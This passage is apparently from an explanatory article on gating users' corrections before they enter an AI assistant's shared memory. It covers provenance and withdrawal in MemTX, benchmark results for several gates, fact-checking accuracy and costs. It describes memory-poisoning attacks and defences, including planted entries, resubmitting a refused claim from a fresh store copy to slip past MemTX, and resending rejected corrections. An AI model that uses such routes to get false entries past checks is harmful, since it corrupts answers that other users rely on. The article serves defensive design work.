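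Accuracy was lower when the models had to call a tool instead of naming an action. Sonnet fell to 52.9%. Gemma4-E4B, another small model, fell from 62.9% to 15.7% and tried to write to memory in 41 of the 70 scenarios. The prompts also differed, so the tools may not have caused the drop. A company should still test its gate as it will be deployed, because a good score on a labelling task may not predict how well the gate works in use.

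A small extra test used 36 messages from real WildChat conversations. Human annotators judged that 21 of them were useful only for the task at hand and that seven should be stored permanently. None of the small models tested did better than a rule that treats everything as temporary. The test did not include the Claude models.

### Writing a claim so that it can be withdrawn

Even a careful gate will sometimes accept a false claim, so it needs a way to undo the change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe a system for AI agents in which saving a claim and relying on it are separate steps. A new entry starts out as tentative, and other agents normally can't see it. It must then pass four checks in order:

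1. The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority rating of at least 0.9.
2. The claim applies at the current time.
3. The claim survives any conflict with existing entries. It fails if a rival entry entered the store while the agent was still working from an older copy. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a user for review.
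4. The claim doesn't depend on an entry that is awaiting withdrawal.

None of these checks involves reading the source. The first relies on a confidence score, and MemTX rates user input highly enough that it skips this check. That is reasonable for an agent that works for one person, but in the schools' store the pupil's claim could replace a true answer from a lower-rated source. A shared system would have to give users less authority on facts about the world and add a support check.

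MemTX is more useful for withdrawing claims. It records *provenance*, meaning where a stored claim came from and how it was changed. Suppose the gate had accepted the pupil's claim by mistake, and the assistant had used it in a revision sheet. When someone withdraws the claim, MemTX also withdraws any conclusions drawn from it and sets the revision sheet aside until the assistant can rebuild it from other sources. If the assistant has already emailed the sheet to a class, MemTX can only record that the error was sent out. It also can't trace a copy whose origin nobody recorded.

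In 90 scripted tests with AI agents, MemTX completed more tasks than eight other methods on four of five models. In a harder set of tests, after MemTX refused an outdated claim, an agent could submit it again from a fresh copy of the store. The rival entry then no longer counted as newer, so MemTX could accept the claim because of its source's authority. With three of the five models, no method stopped this. A user who keeps resubmitting a refused correction might get it accepted in a similar way, so a gate should record its refusals.

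For the teacher's correction, the stored entry should include the new hours, the supporting sentence from the museum's page, the page's address, the date of the check and a link to the old note. It should also include the teacher's message as the reason for the check, not as evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes material that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it.

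Hazoom and colleagues use a similar approach with real users. Their system turns a correction into a short separate entry and doesn't change the company's own documents. An administrator or the person responsible for the subject must approve the entry before it is published, unless the company chooses automatic publication. Each entry also includes the user's feedback, the original question and the time, and the company can delete it without damaging anything else.

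An accepted correction may still fail to reach other users. For 110 real questions that a correction should have helped to answer, Hazoom and colleagues' assistant retrieved a plain entry only 52.3% of the time. When they tested each entry with sample questions and reworded it after failures, the figure rose to 77.3%. Old copies can also appear in search results alongside the new entry. In an example from *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), four of the top five results after a correction were traces of the old answer, although the agent answered correctly that time. After saving the new hours, the gate should search the store as another teacher might and check the results.

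### How the three designs compare

The gate would treat the two invented corrections differently depending on whether it relied only on the user's source, only on its own search or only on a verifier model.

| Design | Relies on | Misses | Great Wall | Harbour Museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's source | The user giving a reliable source | Evidence on the other side, and true corrections without a source | Accepts the claim unless it also rates the blog's reliability | Asks the teacher for a source |
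| Own search | A neutral query and up-to-date results | Facts that nobody has published or that the search can't reach | Finds the encyclopedia article and abstains | Finds the museum's page and accepts |
| Verifier model without sources | What the model learned in training | Recent changes, and errors in what it learned | Probably refuses, because the myth is well known | Can't tell whether the hours have changed |

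The gate's own search handles both examples correctly, but only because someone had published the answers. If the museum had posted its new hours only on a sign at the entrance, the teacher's photo would be the best evidence available. So it makes sense to accept sources from users even when the gate can search.

A verifier model is most useful for interpreting what the user or the search has supplied. It can infer that "seven days a week" includes Monday, or recognize that a page gives the café's hours and not the museum's. But it can also accept claims it shouldn't. In *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), a study of AI agents, a GPT-5.5 judge approved many more of the claims that deserved storing than a rule-based gate did, but it also approved more that didn't.

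### When a correction goes into the weights

A company that trains a model on corrections can check them in the same way, but it has fewer options afterwards. It can't apply a correction only for the user who made it if everyone shares the same weights. It also can't be sure that training on a correction will change only the fact being corrected.

*Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) compares the two kinds of storage in a small experiment. The researchers stored 100 artificial facts and then changed 10 of them. In a store with separate entries, every change worked and all the other facts stayed the same. In a neural memory, which keeps all its facts in shared weights, none of the changes worked and 98.9% of the other facts were damaged. Training a full language model can do much less damage, as Hillel and colleagues' attack showed.

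Withdrawing a correction is also harder, because deleting a training example doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, even if the company recorded where the example came from. A cautious company could keep accepted corrections in a store first, and train only on those that nobody has successfully challenged after several months. The museum's new hours should probably stay in the store permanently, since they could change again before the next model comes out.

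## How well do gates tell true claims from false ones in tests?

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested several gates side by side, and most accepted false claims at least as readily as true ones. The exception was a rule that relied on labels showing which sources were official. The tests used the team's Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which covers shared agent memory. In its main half, the claims come from AI agents in invented scenarios, not from human users. The results show how each kind of gate behaves, but not how many real corrections it would get right.

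### Six agents, one store and a reader

In each run, six copies of a language model share a store for six rounds. The researchers give some of these agents short source texts. The agents then write one-sentence claims based on those texts and on what is in the store. A gate decides what to do with each claim, and all the agents can see accepted claims starting in the next round. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using only the store, and should reply "unknown" if the store doesn't contain the answer.

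One scenario is about an invented county called Croften. In round two, one agent receives a web text naming Petra Kyle as the new head of the county board, while another receives a web text naming Maro Dain. In round four, a third agent receives an official record that confirms Kyle. A gate that accepts any claim with a source may store both names in round two, but one that waits for an official source will store only Kyle.

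Because the facts are invented, no model can know them from training, and the researchers know exactly which claims are true and which texts are copies. But invented facts also can't be looked up, so the tests leave out outside sources that a real gate could use. For example, a search would find an encyclopedia article about the Great Wall but nothing about the Croften county board.

The researchers ran each gate 100 times with each of four models. Three are small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B), and the fourth is Claude Opus 5, a large commercial model from July 2026. In each set of runs, the same model served as the agents, the reader and, if the gate needed one, the verifier.

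One gate accepts every claim and another accepts none. The majority vote counts the sources a claim cites, not agents, and accepts the claim if at least one source supports it and nothing in view contradicts it. The verifier model is given the claim, its sources and the current store, but can't run a search, and it replies with one word for the action it chooses. In these tests, the source-type rule requires a recent official source, and the independence rule treats two texts as copies only if their wording is nearly the same.

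### Only one gate favoured true claims

A useful gate should accept a much larger share of true claims than of false ones. The table gives both acceptance rates for each gate, with the rate for false claims first.

| Gate | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% / 96% | 65% / 46% | 11% / 10% | 67% / 53% |
| Verifier model | 100% / 100% | 99% / 98% | 33% / 32% | 47% / 44% |
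| Source-type rule | 16% / 48% | 15% / 46% | 14% / 13% | 12% / 35% |
| Independence rule | 31% / 13% | 26% / 12% | 12% / 5% | 25% / 11% |

The verifier models differed greatly in how many claims they accepted, but none accepted true claims at a higher rate than false ones. This probably reflects the evidence they had more than their ability. When the two claims about Croften arrive in round two, each is supported by one web text, and nothing indicates that either text is wrong. A better model could reject both claims, but it would have no way to tell which one is true.

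The source-type rule avoids this problem by accepting neither name in round two, so no stored claim contradicts the official record when it arrives. The rule accepted 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones. All its false acceptances came from the ten runs per model in which a false claim carried an official label, so the false-acceptance rate partly depends on how many such runs the researchers included.

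The rule stored about as many true claims with Llama (40) as with Qwen (38). But Llama's agents kept restating facts, so those 40 were a small fraction of the true claims they submitted. This makes the rule misleadingly seem no better than chance with Llama.

The independence rule rejected true claims more often than false ones. Most true claims had only one source, so the rule rejected them. It also accepted some false claims because it counted a reworded copy of their source as a second source. In some scenarios, two agents held separate sources for the same true fact, but the rule still stored nothing, probably because each agent cited only its own source. A gate for users' corrections could have the same problem if two people submitted the same correction with different links, so it would need to pool their evidence before applying the rule.

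Small differences between these rates mean little. The gates didn't all judge the same claims, because what a gate accepts affects what the agents write next. Opus 5 also labelled each claim as stating the true fact, the false one or neither. Its labels matched a person's independent labels on 87% of a sample of 120 claims.

### Why one accepted copy is enough

With Llama, the majority vote accepted only 11% of false claims, but Li and colleagues found that the reader still consulted the store while it contained something false 98% as often as with no gate. The vote rejected hundreds of repeats of false claims, most of which cited no source, but it usually accepted at least one version of each claim.

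Users' corrections could produce a similar result. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts the Great Wall myth one time in ten, and its mistakes vary at random between attempts. If 20 pupils submit the myth, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

So a false acceptance rate for single claims can make a gate look safer than it is against a popular mistake.

When the store held one false claim and no true alternative, the reader repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The set-up made this likely, because the researchers had instructed the reader to use only the store, and it had no other source for the invented facts. An assistant trained on the relevant fact, such as the width of the Great Wall, might do better, although stored falsehoods usually misled the model in Liu and Ding's tests too.

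False claims did considerably less damage when the same store also held a true one. In 160 cases with one claim of each kind, the reader gave only the false answer 15% of the time. In another 46 cases it gave both answers. Opus 5 mentioned the false answer in 16% of its cases, compared with 60% for Qwen. A true claim seemed to help less when there were more false ones. With three or more false claims beside one true claim, the reader gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, but there were just 24 such cases. All the cases with competing claims came from scenarios like the one about Croften, in which an official source settles the matter later.

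This is a reason not to delete an old answer as soon as a gate accepts a correction. If the correction turns out to be false, the old answer may be the only thing in the store that would make the model less likely to rely on it. But keeping every outdated answer would confuse readers when the correction is true, so a system might keep the old answer only for a trial period.

With no gate, the reader gave a false answer in 32% to 47% of runs. The source-type rule cut this to between 6% and 9%, and the reader still gave the true answer in 58% to 65% of the runs that had one. With the independence rule, false answers fell to between 11% and 18%, but true answers fell to 17% at most because the store was empty much of the time. Under the source-type rule, the reader gave the true answer 90% of the time in two of the main types of scenario and never in a third, where the rule had no official source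 to rely on.

The agents' habit of repeating what they had read made the store look better supported without adding many new errors. Opus 5's agents produced 8.3 claims per run when they could read the store and 2.2 when they couldn't, but the number of false claims stayed at about 0.5 per run either way. The test used only the gate that accepts everything, so the extra agreement could still mislead a gate that counts supporters.

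### What Mem0 and A-MemGuard missed

Li and colleagues also tested parts of two existing systems in the same runs. Mem0 is memory software that merges each new entry with similar stored ones. A-MemGuard defends against people who plant harmful entries in an agent's memory.

Mem0 merged 86% of accepted claims into existing entries with Llama and 67% with Gemma. But it often merged a false claim into another copy of itself, and the reader needed only one copy. Removing duplicates doesn't test whether the remaining entry is true. When the gate accepted everything, the store contained a false claim in 50% to 62% of runs with Mem0 and 50% to 63% without it. When the source-type rule screened claims before Mem0, the store contained a false claim in only 6% to 10% of runs, the same as with the rule alone.

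In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a method that retrieves several memories related to a question, has the model reason from each one separately, and flags any memory that produces different reasoning from the rest. For example, "always prioritize urgent-looking emails" seems harmless alone, but it stands out if the other memories lead the agent to distrust a phishing message. In their own tests, the method cut the attack success rate by more than 95%. They assume that most of the agent's memories are genuine, so that a planted one differs from the majority.

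That assumption doesn't hold in the benchmark. The store starts empty, and the first false claim usually got in during the first two rounds, before the store held much that could contradict it. The benchmark also used A-MemGuard for a different purpose, applying its consistency check before storage to compare each new claim with its cited sources and the five most similar stored claims. Since the false claims came with source texts that stated them, they were consistent with their evidence. The check rejected no false claims with Qwen or Opus 5, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. With Opus 5 it also withheld about a third of the true claims.

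These results don't contradict the earlier ones on planted memories. But the pupil's travel blog would pass this check, just as it passes a support check.

### Does a stronger verifier help?

A stronger model helped somewhat when it judged weaker models' claims. In 60 runs with Qwen's agents, Qwen accepted every claim when it acted as its own verifier. Opus 5, judging Qwen's agents, refused 18 of 35 false claims, but it also accepted fewer true claims, 34 compared with Qwen's 45.

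The other half of the benchmark, which the researchers call static, gives a clearer comparison because every verifier judges the same 400 cases. Li and colleagues built these partly from published fact-checks and Wikipedia citations, added invented details about which agent saw what, and fixed the right action for each case in advance. A gate should accept a claim if at least two independent sources support it, and otherwise choose the right way to withhold it.

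Opus 5 had the lowest false acceptance rate, at 7.7%, while the three small models ranged from 22.8% to 28.5%. But it also chose the right action least often, in 41% of cases compared with 43% to 48% for the others. It accepted only 22% of all claims and kept 54% private, so it avoided many false acceptances just by accepting fewer claims.

The published rates allow an estimate of how often this caution led to withholding claims that deserved acceptance. There were about 150 such claims among the 400. Opus 5 accepted roughly 45% of them, and the small models accepted between 70% and 85%. If the three ways of withholding a claim count as one answer, each of the four models was right about three-quarters of the time. A gate that refused everything would have been right about 62% of the time. So Opus 5 and the small models made different kinds of mistakes, but were about equally good at telling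 which claims to accept.

A company could try to correct this by prompting a cautious model to accept more, but the researchers tested each model with only one prompt. Two simple statistical models trained on 600 similar cases did better, choosing the right action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best fixed rule. They had an advantage because the researchers labelled their training examples with the same formula as the test cases, and they needed all the evidence in each case laid out in advance. Still, a company that has already checked a few hundred corrections by hand could train a similar model on them.

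### Fact-checkers and real claims

Research on automated fact-checking gives a better idea of how gates might handle real claims. Many systems use AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. For each claim, a system has to find evidence and decide whether that evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. An evidence gate has to do the same, but the claims in AVeriTeC are public statements, not users' corrections of a model.

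*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning system in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored 33.17%. A system earned a point only if its verdict was right and its evidence covered more than half of the facts in the reference evidence. Systems had to run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. The winner scored 49% on claims about who said what but only 17% on claims about numbers.

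The winner of the 2024 competition scored 63%, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). The lower 2025 score isn't directly comparable, because the 2024 competition allowed larger models and scored evidence by matching words, a method that turned out to have almost no correlation with human ratings. The 2025 score may also be too low, because a system can find good evidence that differs from the reference evidence.

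To see how the systems used the evidence they had found, human raters judged 198 samples themselves. The systems answered "supported" in 80% of cases where the raters thought the evidence supported the claim, 13% where they thought it refuted the claim, and 30% where they thought there wasn't enough evidence. A gate that accepted every claim marked "supported" would therefore accept many claims on which it should have abstained.

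Gates can also fail when they search for evidence. In a check of 20 claims, Akhtar and colleagues found complete evidence for only six when they searched for the claim itself, but for 16 when they searched using questions written by human annotators. A gate that pastes a user's correction into a search engine could miss most of the evidence it needs.

Scores are higher when systems are graded only on their verdicts. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results for the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set. GPT-4o got 53.2% right without any evidence, while InFact, which uses GPT-4o with retrieved documents, got 72.4%, and another system, HerO, got 75.2%. But 61% of these claims are false, so answering "refuted" every time would score 61%.

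In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated finding evidence from judging it. They gave a small Qwen model 100 AVeriTeC claims along with the evidence human annotators had collected. It got 65% right, just below the 66% it would have scored by always answering "refuted". When it had to search a large collection of web pages for each claim instead, its accuracy fell to 36%. Part of the fall was unavoidable, because only 39 of the 100 collections contained every page the annotators had cited.

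The same model also checked claims against Wikipedia. For 65 claims, the right answer was that there wasn't enough information. The model recognised 49 of these when it had only a small set of passages, many of them unrelated to the claim, but just 14 when it could search all of Wikipedia. Nearly all its errors were firm verdicts, "supported" or "refuted", based on pages that discussed the subject without settling the claim. Relevant search results can therefore make a verifier model too confident.

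Some mistakes happened after the model had understood the evidence. For a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model concluded in its reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim but entered "supported" as its verdict. A gate that used only the verdict would have accepted a false claim. Pavlíček and colleagues added rules that caught this contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information". In the runs with the annotators' evidence, such rules changed 24 verdicts across the study's 293 claims. Ten of these changes made a correct verdict wrong, five corrected a wrong verdict, and nine replaced one wrong verdict with another. The most harmful rule looked for words that report speech, and it triggered on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

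Using a larger model did not reliably improve accuracy. In a separate comparison, ten models were given identical evidence for the AVeriTeC claims and got between 48% and 72% right. The small Qwen model scored highest, ahead of a related model with more than ten times as many parameters. When the researchers sent the small model the same 293 requests again, 20 of its verdicts changed, so a user whose correction is rejected might get it accepted by sending it again.

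These fact-checking results come from open models with at most 122 billion parameters, or from GPT-4o, released in 2024. The best models of late 2026 may well do better.

### From test scores to a store people can trust

None of these studies put real users' corrections through a gate and measured what ended up in the store. Real corrections would probably be messier than the test claims. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), the main fact-checking benchmarks all provide clean and complete evidence, but a user might send a blurred photo or a link to a page that no longer loads.

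Even a gate with known acceptance rates could produce a good store or a bad one, depending on how many of the incoming corrections are true. If that share is $p$, the true acceptance rate is $t$ and the false acceptance rate is $f$, the share of accepted corrections that are true is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

With Qwen, the source-type rule had a $t$ of 0.48 and an $f$ of 0.16. If half of all corrections were true, 75% of the accepted ones would be true. If four in five were true, this would rise to 92%. If only one in five were true, it would fall to 43%, so most of the new entries in the store would be false. When $t$ and $f$ are equal, as they nearly were for the verifier models, accepted corrections are no more likely to be true than corrections overall.

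The studies don't measure $p$ for real users, and it could fall as models improve. When a model makes fewer mistakes, users have fewer true corrections to send, but people who believe a myth may dispute the right answer as often as before. A growing share of the corrections the gate accepts would then be false, even if it still accepted true and false ones at the same rates. A company could track this by having people check a random sample of all corrections, both accepted and refused.

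## What does a gate cost?

Even a gate that works well rejects some true corrections. Each check takes time and money, and other users keep getting the old answer until the evidence arrives. Whether a gate is worth having depends mainly on how often users are right and how much harm a false answer does.

### When is a gate better than no gate?

As before, $p$ is the share of corrections that are true, and $t$ and $f$ are the gate's true and false acceptance rates. Let $B$ be the gain from storing a true update, $L$ the loss from storing a false one and $c$ the cost of a check, all in the same unit, such as dollars. The gate's average net value per correction is

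$$V = p\,t\,B - (1-p)\,f\,L - c.$$

Here $p\,t\,B$ is the benefit from accepting true corrections, and $(1-p)\,f\,L$ is the harm from accepting false ones. Refused corrections add nothing because they leave the store unchanged.

A company could also skip the checks and either reject or accept every correction. If it rejects them all, the net value is zero. If it accepts them all, $t$ and $f$ are both 1 and $c$ is zero, so the net value is $pB - (1-p)L$. A gate is worth having only if its net value is higher than both of these.

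In Li and colleagues' tests on AI agents, the source-type rule had a $t$ of 0.481 and an $f$ of 0.161 with Qwen. The calculations below are arithmetic on these benchmark rates, not predictions about real users. Suppose half of all corrections are true, and a false update does three times as much harm as a true one does good ($B = 1$, $L = 3$). Then

$$V = 0.5 \times 0.481 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.161 \times 3 - c \approx -0.001 - c.$$

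So the gate is no better than learning nothing, even before the company pays for the check. About 75% of the accepted corrections are true, but each false one cancels out the benefit of three true ones. Accepting everything would be much worse, with a net value of −1.

If a false update does only as much harm as a true one does good, the gate's value rises to 0.16 before the cost of the check, while accepting everything and accepting nothing are both worth zero. The table leaves out $c$ and shows the best policy at different values of $L/B$, the harm from a false update divided by the gain from a true one.

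| Share of corrections that are true | Accept everything | Use the source-type rule | Accept nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | Below 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
| Half | Below 0.6 | 0.6 to 3 | Above 3 |
| Four in five | Below 2.5 | 2.5 to 12 | Above 12 |

If only one in five corrections is true, the gate helps only when false updates are fairly harmless. A company could use the gate for café opening hours but refuse all user corrections about medicine doses. It could instead require stronger evidence for dose corrections, which would lower $f$ but probably $t$ as well.

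The independence rule does worse. With Qwen, its $t$ was 0.127 and its $f$ was 0.306, so if half of the incoming corrections were true, only 29% of the accepted ones would be. The check would make the company's new entries less reliable than the corrections it received.

A gate whose $f$ is higher than its $t$ is never the best choice, whatever the values of $p$, $B$ and $L$, because it keeps a larger share of the harm than of the good. The company should accept everything if that would do more good than harm, and accept nothing otherwise.

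The formula's simplifications usually make the gate look better than it is. The formula treats each correction as a separate case, although users may repeat a popular myth many times, and each attempt could get it past the gate. It also assumes that the assistant uses every update it stores, but assistants sometimes fail to retrieve them.

### How many true corrections does a gate refuse?

At the source-type rule's rates on Qwen, a gate that received 1,000 corrections, half of them true, would accept about 240 true ones and refuse about 260. It would also accept about 80 false ones and refuse about 420. The formula doesn't count the 260 refused true corrections as a loss, but each one leaves the assistant giving a wrong answer that somebody has already tried to fix. Some of these users may come back with better evidence, although a request for a source may discourage others.

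A gate can reject more true corrections if it splits each one into parts. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on reviewers' comments about research papers. A language model rewrites each comment as a few explicit statements without seeing the paper. A cheaper model then checks each statement against the paper, and the comment gets the score of its lowest-scoring statement. This makes sense because one false statement makes a comment wrong, but a correct comment can also get a low score if the checker misjudges a single statement.

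The choice of checker mattered a lot. MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained to test whether a document supports a claim, gave a very low score to 25.5% of the statements that didn't allege an omission. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, did so for 11.2%. Most of the comments were correct, so many of these low scores were mistakes. The comments contained 3.3 statements on average. If such mistakes were independent, a true comment with three statements would have a 59% chance of getting at least one very low score from MiniCheck-7B and a 30% chance from Jev.

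More computation doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several systems the same prepared evidence for 300 public claims. A model with 9 billion parameters was right about 186 of them, while a related model three times as large was right about only 156. The larger model declined to decide more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. Asking the small model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its score to 196.

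The team also built a more elaborate procedure called a Tribunal. Two models propose quotations for and against the claim, a third judges what each quotation shows, and software works out the verdict. On its own, the Tribunal got only 153 to 164 claims right because it abstained on almost half. In an earlier comparison by the same team, it used 12 to 13 times as many model calls as a single judge and still got slightly fewer claims right. A company that adopts a more cautious gate may mostly get more abstentions.

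### What does a check cost in money and time?

Researchers were studying cheap ways to check claims well before today's models. In 2024, SAFE split long answers into single facts and checked each one with web searches, while MiniCheck showed that small models could judge whether evidence supports a claim nearly as well as much larger ones. Newer systems use the same basic steps, but their prices vary enormously, largely because only some use a large model to read the evidence.

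*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Both authors work for a company that sells claim verification, though they released their data and code. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) gives the cost of a system that checks claims about images by searching for the image and passing the results to GPT-5.1.

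| Check | Cost per 1,000 | Time for one |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against a supplied document, Jev (Do Rosario and Atef) | $0.05 | Not reported |
| Claim against a supplied document, GPT-6 Astra (Do Rosario and Atef) | $8.93 | Not reported |
| Statement against a full research paper, Jev (Song and colleagues) | $0.44 | 0.2 seconds |
| Comment against a full paper, split by GPT-5.5 and checked by Jev (Song and colleagues) | $5.30 | 2.8 seconds |
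| Comment against a full paper, GPT-5.5 alone (Song and colleagues) | $21.70 | 6.3 seconds |
| Search and verdict, ClaimCheck's own system (*ClaimCheck*) | $10 | Not reported |
| Search and verdict, GPT-4o (*ClaimCheck*) | $30 | Not reported |
| Image search and verdict, GPT-5.1 (*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*) | $16 | Not reported |

The *ClaimCheck* prices date from October 2025, and the GPT-5.1 price is for batch processing, which is cheaper but slower. At these rates, checking a million corrections by search would cost about $10,000 to $30,000. Jev could check them for about $50 if somebody had already found the right document for each.

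Search fees can make up much of the bill. According to *Look It Up* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 per 1,000 calls to their search tools, and a typical question needed about one call. A claim with several parts can need several searches. In *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), checking whether people found by four search services met a query's criteria took a separate web search for each criterion and cost an average of $0.86 per query, including $0.75 in search fees.

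Searching also takes longer than reading a document that the gate already has. In *PeopleSearchBench*, the web checks took about 50 seconds per query for each service. *MedProbeBench* (2026) reports 35 to 114 seconds for models with search and about six minutes for one research agent, but its medical-guideline tasks are much larger than a check of one correction. Long documents can be slow to process even without a search. In *InFi-Check* (2026), two small checkers took 34 and 38 seconds per item on long texts, while leading commercial models took about 50 seconds.

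If a user cites a publication, the gate may also have to check the citation. In *HALLMARK* (2026), the median time to check a citation ranged from about one second with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 19 seconds with DeepSeek-R1. Letting models use tools multiplied the cost by two to five without a matching gain in accuracy.

Few of these delays need to hold up a conversation, because the assistant can thank the user, carry on and run the check in the background. The resources a check uses are also often small compared with the harm from storing a false answer, so a more demanding check may be worthwhile.

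In do Rosario and Atef's comparison, Jev and Astra had almost the same overall score, at 73.3% and 73.8%, although Astra cost 187 times as much. But Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims, while Astra passed 14%. The published counts also imply that Jev passed 82% of the supported claims and Astra 73%.

Putting these rates into the formula gives a rough estimate of when the more expensive model is worth its extra cost. The estimate assumes that supported claims are true, so it applies only if the gate's documents are reliable. If half of the corrections are true and a false update does as much harm as a true one does good, the two models are worth about the same before fees. If the harm is three times the good, Astra adds about 0.094$B$ per correction and costs about 0.9 cents more. It is then worth the extra cost if a true update is worth more than about 10 cents, a low threshold for an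 answer that hundreds of people will read.

Jev's low price also depends on somebody stating the claim clearly. In Song and colleagues' tests, Jev did no better than chance on whole review comments from the field of language processing. When GPT-5.5 first rewrote the comments as explicit statements, the two models together did about as well as GPT-5.5 alone. A company checking users' corrections could therefore pay for a large model to write out the claim and use a small one to read the museum's page.

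### What goes out of date while the gate waits?

A background check may take a minute, but the evidence may take days to appear. If the Harbour Museum's website is down, the gate can't confirm the new hours, and teachers keep getting the old ones. At 40 questions a day about the museum, a three-day delay would produce 120 wrong answers. There seems to be no published measurement of how many stored answers are out of date because a gate is waiting for evidence.

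The delay matters more when the new fact will be true for only a short time. If a fact holds for $T$ days, people ask about it at a steady rate and the gate delays the correction by $d$ days, the delay wastes a share $d/T$ of the gain $B$. A three-day delay wastes less than 1% of the gain for opening hours that last a year, but 43% for a road that closes for a week. A notice that tonight's concert is cancelled is worthless by tomorrow.

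Sometimes the required evidence never comes, for example when a source-type rule requires an official source that doesn't exist. So a gate should put a time limit on pending corrections. When the limit runs out, the gate could refer the correction to a person or look for another kind of evidence.

Experiments on a related problem suggest that if the assistant adds a warning to the old answer in the meantime, the wording of the warning matters a lot. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) studied systems that save a model's processed reading of documents so that the model doesn't have to reread them for each question. The tests used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and mostly invented records, and they didn't include corrections from users.

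When Shepard placed one correction next to an outdated memory, the model used it on only about a third of the questions that required combining two facts. With 512 revisions in view, it used the relevant one less than a tenth of the time. When the correction named the question it answered, the model used it more than nine times in ten, but it adopted false values in the same form almost as readily as true ones.

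A vague note about a disputed answer might leave most readers with the old answer, while a specific one could have the same effect as an accepted correction before it has passed the gate. In the museum case, teachers would at least know what to do if the note read, "A visitor reports that the hours changed in September, so please check before you travel." Telling every pupil that somebody disputes the facts about the Great Wall would be much harder to justify.

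Accepting a correction can bring a further delay if the operator then has to update a saved memory. In Shepard's experiments, the least training that kept the memory accurate was about half of what a new memory needed from scratch, using a method that reused part of the older training material in each update. Reusing none of that material took one-fifteenth as much training as reusing all of it, but after 13 updates the memory was no better than one that had never been updated. An operator with this kind of system would probably save up accepted corrections and rebuild the memory at intervals, so users would get the old answer for longer.

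### Which corrections are worth checking?

The easiest way to save money is to check each claim only once. If 20 pupils say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the gate can check the claim once and apply the result to all 20, unless one of them supplies new evidence. This saves 19 checks and leaves the gate one chance to accept the myth by mistake instead of 20.

The number of likely readers also matters, because $B$ and $L$ grow with every person who sees the answer, while $c$ stays the same. Suppose a true update is worth one cent per reader, a false one costs one cent per reader, and half of the corrections are true. At the source-type rule's rates on Qwen, the gate gains 0.16 cents per reader, so a search that costs three cents recovers its cost after about 19 readers. If nobody else is asking about a topic, the gate can wait to check the correction until the next question arrives.

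Errors that could cause serious harm are worth checking for even if few people will see them. One reader given the wrong dose of a medicine may be harmed more than a thousand given the wrong width for a wall. A company could set $L$ by subject in advance, so nobody has to estimate it for each message.

A gate could also check only claims that conflict with the store, because accepting one of these might replace a true answer. But this rule leaves false claims unchecked where the store is empty, which is where they do the most damage. A claim that conflicts with nothing is therefore safe to leave unchecked only if it stays out of the shared store or if an error would do little harm.

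Letting a model choose what to check without guidance would be risky. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how AI agents use a limited number of checks. In the main scenario, an agent inherits six short notes about a business and can look up the sources behind two of them. One note warns against repeating a discount because it had driven customers away. A newer record has withdrawn that warning, but the agent can learn this only by checking the note's source. The agent then has to respond to a competitor's price cut, and the discount is the tempting choice.

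Six Claude and GPT models looked up the warning's source note in 20% of runs, less than the 33% expected from picking two notes at random. When the researcher replaced the warning with neutral text, the models checked the same note in 67% of runs, so they seem to have treated a firm statement as settled. When the warning was out of date, 77% of their decisions still followed it.

The agents had little trouble using the new record once they saw it. When the researcher used one of the two checks to look up the warning's source, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150. Across ten other models, they rose from 92 of 250 to 247 of 250. This intervention required knowing in advance which note was out of date, and a real system wouldn't know that.

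A simple instruction worked just as well in a similar test where three of the notes contained warnings. The researcher told the agents to prioritize notes that set a limit on one of their options, and decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 16 of 150 to 150 of 150. Telling the agents to check the oldest notes first changed nothing. In a separate test, showing the date of the latest record for each note didn't help either.

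Allowing more checks also reduced the problem. The agents looked up the warning's source 5% of the time with one check, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. But a real store may hold thousands of entries, and checking two-thirds of them before each decision would rarely be practical. The scenarios were also scripted so that the outdated note always concerned the tempting option, and the instruction might work less well when the note concerns something else. Still, the results support giving a gate explicit priorities based on what an error would affect.

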